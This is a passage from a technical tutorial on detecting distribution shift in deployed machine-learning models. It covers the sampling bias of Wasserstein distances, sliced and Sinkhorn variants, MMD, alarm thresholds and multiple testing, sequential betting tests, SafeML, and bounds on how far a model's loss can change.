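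The bias nearly disappears once the distributions are far apart. In the running example with 100 points on each side, the average reading is about 0.51, which is 0.01 above the true distance. Noise adds to the area between the two cumulative curves mainly where it changes which curve is higher, and that rarely happens when the gap is wide.

### A ratio to the floor does not measure power

With 100 points on each side, the true W1 in the running example is 2.8 times its noise floor. The JS divergence with ten bins is 0.029 nats, only 1.3 times its floor of 0.0225. These ratios don't show that W1 detects the shift more easily, because squaring every W1 reading would raise its ratio to nearly 7, yet a monitor that squared its threshold too would raise exactly the same alarms.

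To compare the two measures, we need their power at the same false alarm rate. When the data has not changed, about 5% of W1 readings exceed 0.30. With the shift in the running example, about 92% of windows give a W1 reading above this level. At the same false alarm rate, the ten-bin JS divergence detects the shift in 64% of windows, and the comparison of averages detects it in 94%.

The ten-bin test detects other changes more often than W1 does. Suppose the ten bins, which each hold 10% of the training data, alternately hold 15% and 5% of the operational data. The JS divergence is 0.034 nats, and the ten-bin test detects the change in roughly 70% of windows. But the mass has only moved between neighbouring bins, so the average W1 reading rises from 0.18 to about 0.21, and few windows reach 0.30.

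### Many dimensions

For one feature, four times as much data halves the noise floor, but with many features, halving it takes far more. Suppose the data are uniform on a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Each point in the window has to travel at least as far as the nearest reference point, so W1 cannot be smaller than the average distance to the nearest reference point. With 1,000 reference points, this average is at least 0.43, about a third of the average distance between two random points in the cube. With a million reference points, the lower bound is 0.22.

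Chewi and colleagues prove the general result by counting how much of the cube n points can cover:

1. Divide the d-dimensional cube into 2n equal cells, each with sides of length (2n)^(−1/d).
2. The n sample points occupy at most n cells, so at least half of the cells are empty, and these hold at least half of the distribution's mass.
3. In three or more dimensions, a fixed share of the mass in each empty cell lies at least 1/d of a side length from the cell's walls, so it has to travel at least that far to reach a sample point.
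4. W1 between the sample and the true distribution is therefore at least a constant times n^(−1/d).

The argument holds for any n points, so even a carefully chosen sample is subject to the limit. Halving an error of n^(−1/d) takes 2^d times as much data, which is 8 times in three dimensions and 1,024 times in ten.

A second argument shows that random samples do about as well as this limit allows. Divide the cube into cells with sides of length s. By chance, some cells hold too many sample points and others too few, and the total surplus is about √(s^(−d)/n). Moving this surplus to nearby cells adds about s times this amount, or s^(1 − d/2)/√n, to the Wasserstein distance. In one dimension the largest cells contribute most, and the distance is about 1/√n. In three or more dimensions the contribution grows as the cells shrink, until each holds about one point and the distance is about n^(−1/d).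 In two dimensions cells of all sizes contribute, which adds a logarithmic factor.

Richard Dudley established these rates for W1 in the late 1960s. Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin later proved bounds for the other Wasserstein distances, including for unbounded data. Chewi and colleagues show that no other way of estimating a distribution from n points has a better worst-case rate. Better rates are possible for distributions with smooth densities. If the density has one well-behaved derivative, a suitable estimator's error falls as n^(−2/(d+2)), so halving the error in ten dimensions takes 64 times as much data instead of 1,024 times as much.

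A monitor could subtract the floor, since readings vary little from sample to sample, but the result would understate a small shift. Replacing one of n points changes W1 by at most the diameter of the data divided by n, so readings scatter around their average by only about 1/√n in any dimension. To see why a small shift is understated, suppose every operational point moves by the same vector v. This changes the total squared distance of every possible matching by the same amount, so the best matching stays the same and the squared W2 between the samples rises by |v|² on average. If the floor for W2 is 0.43, a shift of length 0.1 raises the reading only to about 0.44.

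Chewi and colleagues attribute the low power of W1 in many dimensions to the range of changes it can detect. A test based on W1 checks for every kind of difference at once, including changes in fine detail that only enormous samples would reveal. A comparison of means misses most of these differences but is very sensitive to a shift. They also note that a different test can detect changes with a W1 of about n^(−2/d). This is a large improvement, but halving the smallest detectable change in ten dimensions still requires 32 times as much data.

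### Low intrinsic dimension

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, show that how fast the sampling error in W1 falls depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the data. Covering a curve with balls of diameter ε takes about 1/ε of them, and covering a surface takes about 1/ε², however many coordinates each point has. If the number grows as ε^(−s), the data have an intrinsic dimension of s, and the error falls at about n^(−1/s) when s is above 2. The count can leave out a small share of the data, so a few stray points don't slow the rate. A language model's embedding may have 768 coordinates, but real embeddings do not fill the space, so the error can fall faster than n^(−1/768), a rate at which no realistic amount of data would make a difference.

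The dimension can also change with the scale. At a coarse scale, data in a few tight clusters look like a few separate points, so a small sample can represent them well. Once the error is as small as the clusters, how fast it keeps falling depends on the dimension within each cluster. Weed and Bach prove that the error can therefore fall quickly at small sample sizes and slowly at large ones, so a noise floor measured on short windows can't be safely extrapolated to much longer ones.

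Genans and Wintenberger (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport*, estimate both the sampling error and the intrinsic dimension without solving a transport problem:

1. Take n points from the reference data as a support set.
2. Take other points from the same data, and average their distances to the nearest support point.
3. Repeat with a support set η times as large.
4. Divide ln η by the difference between the logarithms of the two averages. The result is the estimated dimension.

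In the ten-dimensional cube, a thousandfold increase in support points reduced the distance from 0.434 to 0.218, so the formula gives ln 1000 / ln(0.434/0.218) ≈ 10. The average distance in step 2 equals the W1 distance from the distribution to the support points when the points are weighted to minimize that distance. Ordinary samples weight every point equally, so their error is at least this large.

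Genans and Wintenberger tested the method on data with 20 coordinates and an effective dimension of 10. In one case, 80% of the points came from a two-dimensional cube and 20% from a ten-dimensional one. Standard estimators of dimension failed on such mixtures, while the new method and an older one based on full transport problems both estimated a dimension of about 10. The new method took less than 0.1 seconds, and the older one took about 10 seconds.

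### Smoothing with the Sinkhorn divergence

The Sinkhorn divergence spreads each point's mass over many destinations, which smooths out much of the fine detail that makes W1 so noisy. Genans and Wintenberger cite an error bound for it proportional to λ^(−d/2)/√n, where λ is the weight of the entropy term and d can be the intrinsic dimension. With λ fixed, four times as much data halves the bound. But the bound still depends on d. In ten dimensions, halving λ to get closer to the true Wasserstein distance multiplies the bound by 32, and offsetting this takes 1,024 times as much data.

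A fixed λ is acceptable if the monitor only has to detect changes larger than the blur. If λ is very large, the plan spreads the mass from every point across all destinations in proportion to each destination's mass. With squared distance as the cost, the Sinkhorn divergence then becomes the squared distance between the two means. That is still 0.25 in the running example, but it would be zero if only the spread had changed.

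When the distance itself matters, Genans and Wintenberger use extrapolation to reduce the errors from both smoothing and sampling. They choose λ based on the sample size and intrinsic dimension so that both errors shrink at the same rate. They compute the divergence with n and with 2n points and extend the trend to unlimited data, much as Abdelaleem and colleagues did for mutual information. In ten dimensions, the result is 10.6 times the 2n-point estimate minus 9.6 times the n-point estimate. These weights amplify noise, so the method averages the n-point estimate over several random subsamples.

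They tested this on 1,000 images at a time, which they altered by a known transport map so that they knew the true distance. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the error in the squared W2 fell from 1.21 with the plain Sinkhorn divergence to 0.09, and on handwritten digits it fell from 0.79 to 0.22. Extrapolating in λ alone left an error of 1.01 on the photographs, which suggests that most of the error came from sampling. The calculation took about three seconds instead of one. The theory behind the method assumes that the sampling error follows the form of the bound exactly, which existing proofs do not fully establish.

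### The price of slicing

The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids the problem of dimension because it compares only one-dimensional projections of the data. For data with a limited range, its p-th power has an error of about 1/√n in any dimension. However, it also gives the weaker signal described earlier. If only one of d features shifts by 0.5, the sliced W2 is 0.5/√d, which is 0.018 when d is 768.

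The floor does not shrink in the same way. If the 768 features are independent and follow N(0,1), every projection also follows N(0,1), so the floor with 100 points on each side is still at least 0.18, ten times the shift. Averaging over directions reduces the scatter of the readings, so comparing the shift with the floor is again a poor guide to power. A better guide is the difference between the two sample means, whose squared length divided by d is one component of the squared sliced W2. Under noise alone, this squared length averages 15.4 with a standard deviation of 0.78. The shift adds only 0.25, so a sliced test would almost always miss it, although a test on the one shifted feature would have 94% power. With 1,000 points on each side, the standard deviation falls to 0.078 and the shift becomes detectable.

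Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, combine the sliced distance with a permutation test. They prove that with L directions and at least n points on each side, the test reliably detects any shift whose sliced W_p^p exceeds a constant divided by the square root of the smaller of n and L. No test can improve on the 1/√n rate for all data with a limited range. The number of directions should grow with the number of points, since a monitor with 10,000 points and 50 directions gets the guarantee for only 50 points. Halving the smallest shift covered by the guarantee takes 4 times as much data for sliced W1 and 16 times as much for sliced W2, because the W2 guarantee applies to the squared distance.

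The permutation test needs little extra computation, since the projections and their sorted order stay the same when the labels change. In 2,000 trials on unchanged data with 50 points on each side and 60 features, the false alarm rate was between 4.8% and 5.0%, close to the intended 5%.

Tran and Schreuder compared the sliced test's power with that of tests based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares averages of many smooth functions of the data. The sliced test was competitive when two of 60 features had a larger spread. It also distinguished points on the surface of a five-dimensional ball from points throughout the ball well, although one MMD test did better. But it was weaker than all three MMD tests when the mean of a 60-dimensional bell curve shifted, which fits the dilution described above. Using more directions steadily increased its power in that case but required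 more computation.

Another option is to search for informative directions instead of drawing them at random. In the same study, a projected Wasserstein test used half of the data to choose a three-dimensional projection and the other half to run the test. It had the highest power when the spread of two of the 60 features changed, but the sliced test clearly outperformed it on the ball.

### Heavy tails

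The 1/√n rate also requires that extreme values are not too common. Tran (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Estimating Powered Sliced Wasserstein Functionals*, works out how the error in the sliced W_p^p depends on the data's moments. A feature has a finite moment of order r if the average of |x|^r is finite, and heavier tails leave fewer finite moments. In the worst case allowed by a limit on the moment of order r, the best possible error is

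- about n^(−1/2) if r is above 2p
- about n^(−(r−p)/r) if r is between p and 2p
- no smaller than a constant if r equals p, however large the samples.

A simple case shows where these rates come from. If a fraction 1/n of the data lies at a distance of n^(1/r), those points add exactly 1 to the moment of order r and n^(1/r)/n to W1, but a sample of n points contains none of them about 37% of the time. With r = 1.5 and n = 1,000, a monitor could therefore miss one point in 1,000 at a distance of 100, which contributes 0.1 to W1. With r = 1, the missed points are at a distance of n and always contribute 1, so more data does not help.

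For W1, a finite moment of order slightly above 2 is enough for the fast rate, but W2 needs one of order slightly above 4. Payments, insurance claims and response times can fail this condition. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* gives an upper bound on W2² that weights each gap between the cumulative curves by how far from zero it occurs, which helps explain why tails matter more for W2.

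Tran also proves that computing the distance directly from the samples is as good as any other method, up to a constant factor, when r is above p and different from 2p. At exactly 2p, there is a small logarithmic gap between this estimate's error and the proven lower bound for any method. A more sophisticated estimator of the same quantity therefore can't solve the problem of heavy tails. Taking logarithms or capping extreme values can help, but this changes what the distance measures.

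### Subtracting the permutation mean

The reshuffles in a permutation test also measure the noise floor, without assumptions about the shape or dimension of the data. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) uses them to correct W1. It tests whether language models can produce random numbers from a described distribution, such as the number of events in an hour when the average is 18. For each task, it compares 100 independent answers from a model with 10,000 values from the correct distribution, then recomputes W1 for 999 random reshuffles of the pooled values. Subtracting the mean of the reshuffled distances from the observed W1 gives a debiased distance. Dividing that by the standard deviation of the reshuffled distances gives a z-score, which makes tasks with different units comparable.

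A z-score near zero means the observed distance is typical of chance. On tasks that described a distribution in words, the average z-score was 9.0 for GPT-5.4 and 1.6 for the much smaller Ministral-3-3B. Ministral's lower average does not mean its answers were right, since a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected them in 79% of these tasks, even at a strict significance level of 0.0001.

Subtracting the permutation mean is correct when nothing has changed, because the debiased distance then averages zero. But it overcorrects when the data has moved, because the bias is large only when the distributions are close, and the correction always subtracts the full noise floor. In the running example with 100 points on each side, the average reading is 0.51 and the average over reshuffles is 0.19, so the debiased distance is 0.32, while the true distance is 0.5. For W2 and a pure shift, subtracting the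 squared floor from the squared reading is more accurate, because the squared floor and the squared shift add. The debiased W1 is therefore better suited to checking whether there is a shift than to measuring a large one.

The z-score grows with the amount of data, so it doesn't measure the size of the shift either. The shift in the running example has a z-score of about 5 with 100 points in each sample and more than 20 with 1,000. A monitor that tracks z-scores over time needs to keep the sizes of its window and reference sample constant, or data from busy days will appear to have drifted further than data from quiet ones.

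## How is a distance turned into an alarm?

With 100 points on each side, 5% of unchanged windows in the running example give a W1 above 0.30, so a single reading of 0.35 would justify an alarm. A monitor that takes a reading every day, for many features, needs a higher threshold. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, describe the procedure that most monitors repeat as data arrive:

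1. Select a window of recent data to compare with the reference sample.
2. Reduce both samples to a summary, such as embeddings or model outputs.
3. Compute a distance between the summaries.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

### Choosing what to compare

If the summary comes from the monitored model, the reference sample should contain only data that was not used in the model's training. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so their outputs on new data would differ from their outputs on training data even without a shift.

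The reference sample should also match the conditions of the window. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a model that classifies photographs of animals taken by day and by night. A window from the night contains only dark images, while the reference contains both kinds, so a test for equal distributions would raise an alarm every night. The engineer could compare night images only with night images. A monitor can also record a context variable, such as the time of day or a patient's age, and react only to differences that the context does not explain.

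### Maximum mean discrepancy

Many monitors use a distance from outside the two families, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are. A common choice is exp(−(x − y)²/2h²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls. If x and x′ are independent points from P, and y and y′ are independent points from Q, then

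MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between them. In the running example with h = 1, the average similarity is 0.577 within each distribution and 0.554 between them, so MMD² is 0.047. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if P and Q are identical.

Like W1, MMD is the largest difference in means over a class of functions, but MMD's functions are smoother and have bounded values, so it levels off when distributions are far apart, as the JS divergence does. Its sampling error shrinks as 1/√n in any number of dimensions, but its power to detect a shift depends on the bandwidth and on how many features have changed. Singh shifted the ages in census records by 5 to 20 years and left the other 13 features unchanged. MMD with default settings detected almost none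 of these shifts, while single-feature Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected up to 90% of them.

An exact calculation compares every pair of points, which is too slow for millions of rows. Random Fourier features approximate the kernel with a few hundred random waves. The monitor evaluates each wave at every point, averages the values within each sample, and adds up the squared differences between the averages, so computing time grows only in proportion to the number of points.

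The current practice of reducing data and then testing it largely follows the 2018 experiments of Rabanser and colleagues, which later studies use as a benchmark. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* reproduced their detection rates for three tests with average errors of 0.03 to 0.05. With 1,000 photographs, the hardest changes to detect were adversarial ones, which alter pixels slightly to fool a classifier. MMD detected 7% of them and single-pixel tests detected none.

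### A threshold from unchanged data

A lower threshold detects shifts sooner but raises more false alarms, as *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains. To know how many more, an engineer needs distances measured on data that has not changed. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) notes that the threshold has to be set in advance, because one chosen after the drift has little practical use.

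The permutation test described earlier provides such readings, but it measures only sampling noise. Real data also varies between weekdays and weekends or between hospital wards. Thresholds based on past windows from normal operation allow for this variation, but they require many windows. If all the readings are interchangeable, a new reading exceeds the highest of k earlier ones with probability 1/(k + 1). Setting the threshold at the highest reading from 29 past windows therefore gives a false alarm rate of 1 in 30, and a rate of 1% requires 99 windows.

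The DataEval software library's tutorial *Monitor shifts in operational data* converts 5,717 training photographs into embeddings of 512 numbers each, splits them into five chunks, and uses the chunks to learn a normal range for each detector. One detector measures the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbours in the reference data, and its normal range is 17.8 to 18.6. Two later chunks of clean images give 18.0 and 18.3, within that range, and three chunks with mostly or only noisy images give 20.1 to 20.3, above it.

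The tutorial sets the limits for one detector by hand. This detector trains a classifier to separate new images from the reference and scores it from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The alarm limit is 0.55 for the whole dataset, but the tutorial raises it to 0.65 for chunks. One clean chunk scores 0.62, so the lower limit would have caused a false alarm.

When there are too few past readings to set an alarm threshold directly, an engineer can fit a curve to the largest ones and extrapolate. Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, tested this method on scores assigned to individual data points, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. The actual rate was between 0.96% and 1.14% on five datasets with up to 16 features, but 1.8% with 36 features and 4.1% with 64. For a target of 0.1%, the rate with 64 features was 1.2%, twelve times the target. Asadi attributes the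 error to the underlying density model, which becomes less accurate in high dimensions.

### Thirty days and fourteen features

A test with a 5% false alarm rate that runs once a day raises an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. If the days are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing 14 independent features separately each day takes 420 tests over the same period, with 21 expected false alarms and a 51% chance of at least one on any given day.

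A Bonferroni correction for the number of tests keeps the probability of any false alarm during the month to at most 5%, but it reduces each test's power, the probability of detecting a real shift. For the comparison of averages in the running example, with 100 points on each side, correcting for 30 days reduces the power from 94% to 65%, and correcting for 14 features as well reduces it to 38%. A lasting shift is tested again every day, so even at 38% power, detection would take only 2.7 days on average if each day's test used fresh samples.

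An engineer may prefer to choose an acceptable false alarm rate. One false alarm per year on a single feature corresponds to a daily level of 1/365, or 0.27%. At that level, the same comparison detects the shift in 71% of windows.

DataEval suggests another way to reduce false alarms, which is to run several detectors and take a majority vote. If four detectors each had an independent 5% false alarm rate, at least three would raise a false alarm together only 0.05% of the time. But the detectors all use the same data, so their errors tend to coincide. A majority vote can also miss a real change that only one detector picks up.

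The daily tests are not independent either if they share a reference sample. If the 100 reference points in the running example happened to average 0.2 instead of 0, the comparison of averages would raise a false alarm in 22% of unchanged windows until someone replaced the reference.

If a monitor runs a test after every new data point, its windows overlap. Almost all the data in one test is also in the next, so the readings barely differ, and when one is below the threshold, the next probably is too. Cobb and Van Looveren found that a threshold designed for a single test then produces false alarms at rates orders of magnitude below the nominal one. The threshold is therefore too high, and the monitor misses shifts it could have detected. Cobb and Van Looveren recommend simulating the whole monitor on reshuffled reference data and choosing thresholds that give the desired time between false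 alarms.

### Betting against the training distribution

A correction for 30 days of tests does not cover tests run after that. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any fixed-sample test will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated forever. Sequential methods instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains the idea through gambling. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new data point, on terms that are fair if nothing has changed. In that case, the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that their actual wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. An alarm triggered at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole lifetime.

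In the running example, the gambler can multiply the wealth by q(x)/p(x) after each point x, where p and q are the densities of P and Q. If the data still follows P, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. If the data follows Q, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by KL(Q‖P), or 0.125 nats, per point, so reaching ln 20 = 3.0 nats takes about 24 points.

Unlike this gambler, a monitor does not know Q. A gambler who bets on a shift of 1 when the true shift is 0.5 has an average growth of zero and may never raise an alarm. A safer strategy is to divide the starting wealth among several possible shifts. If it is split equally among ten shifts and one of them is correct, the tenth bet on that shift has to grow by a factor of 200 for the total to reach 20, which takes about 42 data points.

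The time of the change is also unknown. While the data is unchanged, the gambler in the example loses 0.125 nats per point on average, so if the change comes after 1,000 points, the gambler needs about 1,000 more just to recover the losses. The gambler can avoid this by reserving some wealth for bets that start later. If a share 1/(t(t + 1)) of the wealth goes to a bet that starts at point t, the shares add up to 1 and a change at point 1,000 takes about 135 points to detect. Farran's monitor combines bets in a similar way to check whether a model's predicted probabilities fit the actual outcomes. On a simulated benchmark, it detected about as many changes as the best competing methods, but it took much longer when the drift was local.

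A monitor also has to work without knowing P. Conformal test martingales bet on the rank of each new score among all earlier ones, since every rank is equally likely if nothing has changed. After a shift, however, the new scores join the comparison group, and later ones start to look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids this by ranking new scores only against a fixed reference. Successive ranks then depend on one another, but the dependence follows an exact rule. For example, 99 reference scores create 100 gaps, counting the two ends. Ten new scores raise the total to 110, and if four of them fall into the same original gap, they split it into five. If nothing has changed, the next score is equally likely to fall into any of the 110 gaps. Its probability of landing in the original gap is therefore 5/110, or 4.5%, and bets at those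 odds are fair.

All of these guarantees require data points to be interchangeable under normal conditions. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes how this requirement can fail for forecasting models. One forecast error can depend on the last, and overlapping forecasts or updates to the model can strengthen the dependence. A run of similar errors may then look like a shift.

Sequential tests can also track a model's errors instead of its inputs, as in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). The alarm then responds only to harmful shifts, but the monitor usually needs at least some true labels.

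### A test on 137.5 million rows

The Trendyol data in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* comes from a table that feeds the retailer's recommendation system. The table had no real outcomes, so the researchers gave each of its 137.5 million rows an artificial label based on image similarity. Starting 60% of the way through the data, they changed some labels to follow a rule based on text similarity and left all other columns unchanged. They then compared each of 50 successive windows of about 2.75 million rows with a fixed reference, using ten features and the label.

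The change affected up to 26% of the labels in a window in the strong version and up to 1.4% in the weak version. The table shows averages over four patterns of drift (sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring). r is the correlation between the readings and the expected amount of change in each window.

| Test | Drift | r | Drifted windows detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with random Fourier features, calibrated threshold | strong | 0.940 | 80.4% | 3.2% |
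| MMD with random Fourier features, calibrated threshold | weak | −0.09 | 0% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein, fixed threshold of 0.05 | strong | 0.819 | 82.7% | 10% |
| Sliced Wasserstein, fixed threshold of 0.05 | weak | 0.03 | 14% | 10% |
| Single-feature Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Bonferroni correction | both | −0.09 | 100% | 100% |

The two joint distances tracked strong drift well. MMD's higher correlation is weak evidence that it is the better measure, because the study ran each scenario only once and the error margins overlap. The difference in false alarms has more to do with the thresholds, since the researchers calibrated MMD's on 29 windows from before the drift but used a default value for the sliced distance.

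The same default gave false alarms in 50% to 100% of comparisons on the image benchmark, where samples were far smaller. No fixed value can suit both cases, because the noise floor depends on sample size. For a feature that follows N(0,1), the floor is above 0.05 unless each sample has roughly 1,300 points or more. With Trendyol's 100,000 reference rows and much larger windows, it is about 0.004, so most of the sliced distance's false alarms there probably came from real differences between parts of the table.

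MMD's false alarms came from a real change in the data that the researchers had not introduced. Its false alarm rate of 3.2% is one window per scenario and, judging by the readings, it was the same window each time. The product collections in that window were 19% larger on average than those in the reference, and their similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower. That window also largely determined the calibrated threshold, and 29 readings are too few to guarantee the 1% false alarm rate the researchers were aiming for.

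The single-feature tests failed because of two columns of identification numbers. The tests compared a reference sample, the first 10,000 rows of one table, with the first 20,000 rows of each window, so the two samples contained different ranges of these numbers. This produced a gap of about 0.20 between the cumulative distribution functions whether or not there was drift, compared with about 0.06 for the label. A Bonferroni correction cannot fix this because it only allows for chance differences. Drawing both samples at random or removing the identification columns might help.

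A test on the label alone might have detected the weak drift, provided that the share of positive labels did not normally vary as much between windows. The drift was designed to raise that share by about 0.6 percentage points, more than four times the sampling error of a share measured on 100,000 rows. The joint distances also included ten columns that had not changed, which diluted the change in the label.

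### SafeML

Aslansefat and colleagues introduced SafeML in 2020 as a method for monitoring classifiers in safety-critical systems. *Q-SafeML* (2025) notes that it is one of the few techniques cited in DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning. Before deployment, SafeML stores the cumulative distribution function of every feature for each class in the training data. In operation, it collects a batch of inputs, groups them by predicted class, and measures how far each group is from the stored functions, using a distance such as Wasserstein or Kolmogorov–Smirnov. If the distance is below a threshold, the system accepts the classifier's predictions. If it is slightly above, the system collects more data, and if it is far above, a human operator or another fallback takes over.

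The original method left the batch size and the threshold to the user. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, set the batch size with a power analysis, which calculates how many points a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For a comparison of two averages at the 5% level with 80% power, the standard formula is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where n is the number of points on each side and d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. In the running example d is 0.5, so n is 63.

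Farhad and colleagues applied power analysis to a classifier of driving styles in the car simulator CARLA. The largest required sample size was 91. They added a 30% margin and used 120 samples, which is four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second. This is probably too few, because the formula assumes independent points and successive frames are nearly identical. The formula is also meant for averages, and tests based on other distances can have different power.

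One method bases the threshold on the classifier's errors instead of on unchanged data. In one test, misclassified points had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.00014 from the training data, compared with 0.00003 for correctly classified points. The method starts at the average distance of misclassified data and raises the threshold in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation until the alarms separate good batches from bad ones. This ties the alarm more closely to classification errors, which matter to a safety engineer, but it requires labelled errors from development and does not fix the false alarm rate in advance.

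The approach worked for a moderate driving style, but the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse for a dangerous one. The test was also easy, because it compared only batches with 80% accuracy and batches in which every prediction was wrong. On images of traffic signs, the distances completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. Most of the errors came from a type of sign that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

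Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, connect SafeML to an automatic response in a simulated convoy of vehicles. The monitor computes a Wasserstein distance and a p-value for each colour channel of a traffic sign image. By their formula, it marks the image as unreliable if any of the three p-values is at most 0.01, so it could reject up to 3% of ordinary images. A probabilistic model combines this result with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors. If the classifier seems unreliable, the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

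### Who acts on an alarm

When real shifts are rare, most alarms are false even if the test is good. Suppose one day in 100 has a real shift, and a monitor detects 94% of shifts but raises a false alarm on 5% of the other days. Only 16% of its alarms would be real. Singh warns that engineers who receive too many false alarms begin to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

Hodge and colleagues recommend an update strategy that specifies in advance how to respond to an alarm, assess its impact and correct the problem. The right response depends on the cause. DataEval's tutorial advises engineers to consider retraining the model on operational data, but if a sensor is broken or someone has changed the units of a feature, retraining would build the fault into the model.

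In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that tools largely automate problem detection, but people still do much of the configuring of monitors, investigating of alarms and responding to them. Evidence that the tools help is scarce. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation and only nine tested monitoring in live production.

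Software manuals can also encourage misreadings of test results. Red Hat's *Monitoring data drift*, a guide to a commercial platform, shows how to run a recurring test on four features and one output of a credit model. It recommends a cut-off of 0.05 for each p-value and doesn't mention correcting for the number of tests. If the five measurements were independent, 23% of checks on unchanged data would raise at least one alarm. The guide also describes the p-value as the probability that the new data comes from the training distribution, and interprets values of 0.34 and 0.82 as "a little drift". If nothing has changed, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so neither value is evidence of drift.

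*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper proposes testing first for a change in the data and then for a loss of performance. The second test's null hypothesis is that performance has fallen by no more than a margin that clinicians consider acceptable, so a trivial decline does not count as a failure. If the loss is larger, the hospital looks for the affected patient groups and collects new labels for them.

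Dolin and colleagues prefer two-sample tests to models that update themselves continuously, which need frequent labels and leave regulators without a fixed version to inspect. They also reject conformal methods, partly because patients from the same hospital or period are not interchangeable. But two-sample tests also assume independent data points. Their formal framework compares one time before deployment with one time after it, so a hospital that ran the tests monthly would still need to correct for repeated testing or use a sequential method.

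## What does a small distance guarantee about the model's error?

If a monitor's readings stay low, an engineer can conclude, under certain conditions, that the model is still about as accurate as it was in testing. Two inequalities support this conclusion by limiting how much the model's average loss can change. The loss is a number that scores each prediction against the correct answer, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

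### Two bounds

Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss of a fixed model on input x with target y. If ℓ changes by at most L per unit of distance between data points, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives

|E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ]| ≤ L · W1(P, Q)

The second bound limits the tails of the loss instead of its slope. A loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter s if E_Q[exp(λ(ℓ − E_Q[ℓ]))] is at most exp(λ²s²/2) for every λ. Any loss between a and b meets this condition with s = (b − a)/2. The bound then takes four steps:

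1. For any function f, KL(P‖Q) is at least E_P[f] − ln E_Q[e^f], the inequality behind MINE.
2. Choose f = −λ(ℓ − E_Q[ℓ]) with λ above 0. The first term becomes λ times the rise in the average loss, and the logarithm is at most λ²s²/2.
3. The rise is therefore at most KL(P‖Q)/λ + λs²/2.
4. The best choice, λ = √(2·KL)/s, makes this limit equal to s·√(2·KL(P‖Q)).

A negative λ gives the same limit on a fall in the loss.

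In the running example, a loss between 0 and 1 has s = 0.5, so the KL bound allows the expected loss to change by at most 0.5 × √0.25 = 0.25. Total variation gives a tighter limit of 0.20. A model that is wrong exactly when the feature exceeds 0.25 reaches this limit, with an error rate of 40% in training and 60% in operation.

The table applies the bounds to some of the earlier cases, assuming the loss lies between 0 and 1, depends on one feature, and has a slope of at most 1.

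| Change in the data | Limit from W1 | Limit from KL(P‖Q) | Limit from total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) to N(0.5,1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Uniform on [0,1] to uniform on [0.1,1.1] | 0.1 | none | 0.10 |
| N(0,1) rounded to 0.01 | 0.0025 | none | none |
| 1% of N(0,1) moved to 50 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

For a loss between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein bound guarantees nothing once L·W1 reaches 1. It never guarantees anything about the error rate, because the underlying loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the model's decision boundary and so has no finite L. Smoother losses have a finite L, but it can be enormous for a deep network. If each of ten layers can double the distance between two inputs, the whole network can multiply it by 1,024, and the bound guarantees nothing for any W1 above 0.001. The KL bound guarantees nothing above 2 nats. When the KL divergence is infinite, an engineer can use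 √(2·JS) instead, which is again about 0.25 in the running example and guarantees nothing once JS reaches 0.5 nats.

A bound that isn't empty can still be much larger than the true rise in loss. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2022) considers a model that always predicts the average of its training data, with squared error as the loss. In the running example, with unlimited training data, the average loss rises by 0.25, from 1 to 1.25, while the paper's bound on the rise is 0.87. For a shift of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the true rise is 0.0025 and the bound is 0.071. The Wasserstein bound is empty in both cases, because the slope of the squared error has no limit.

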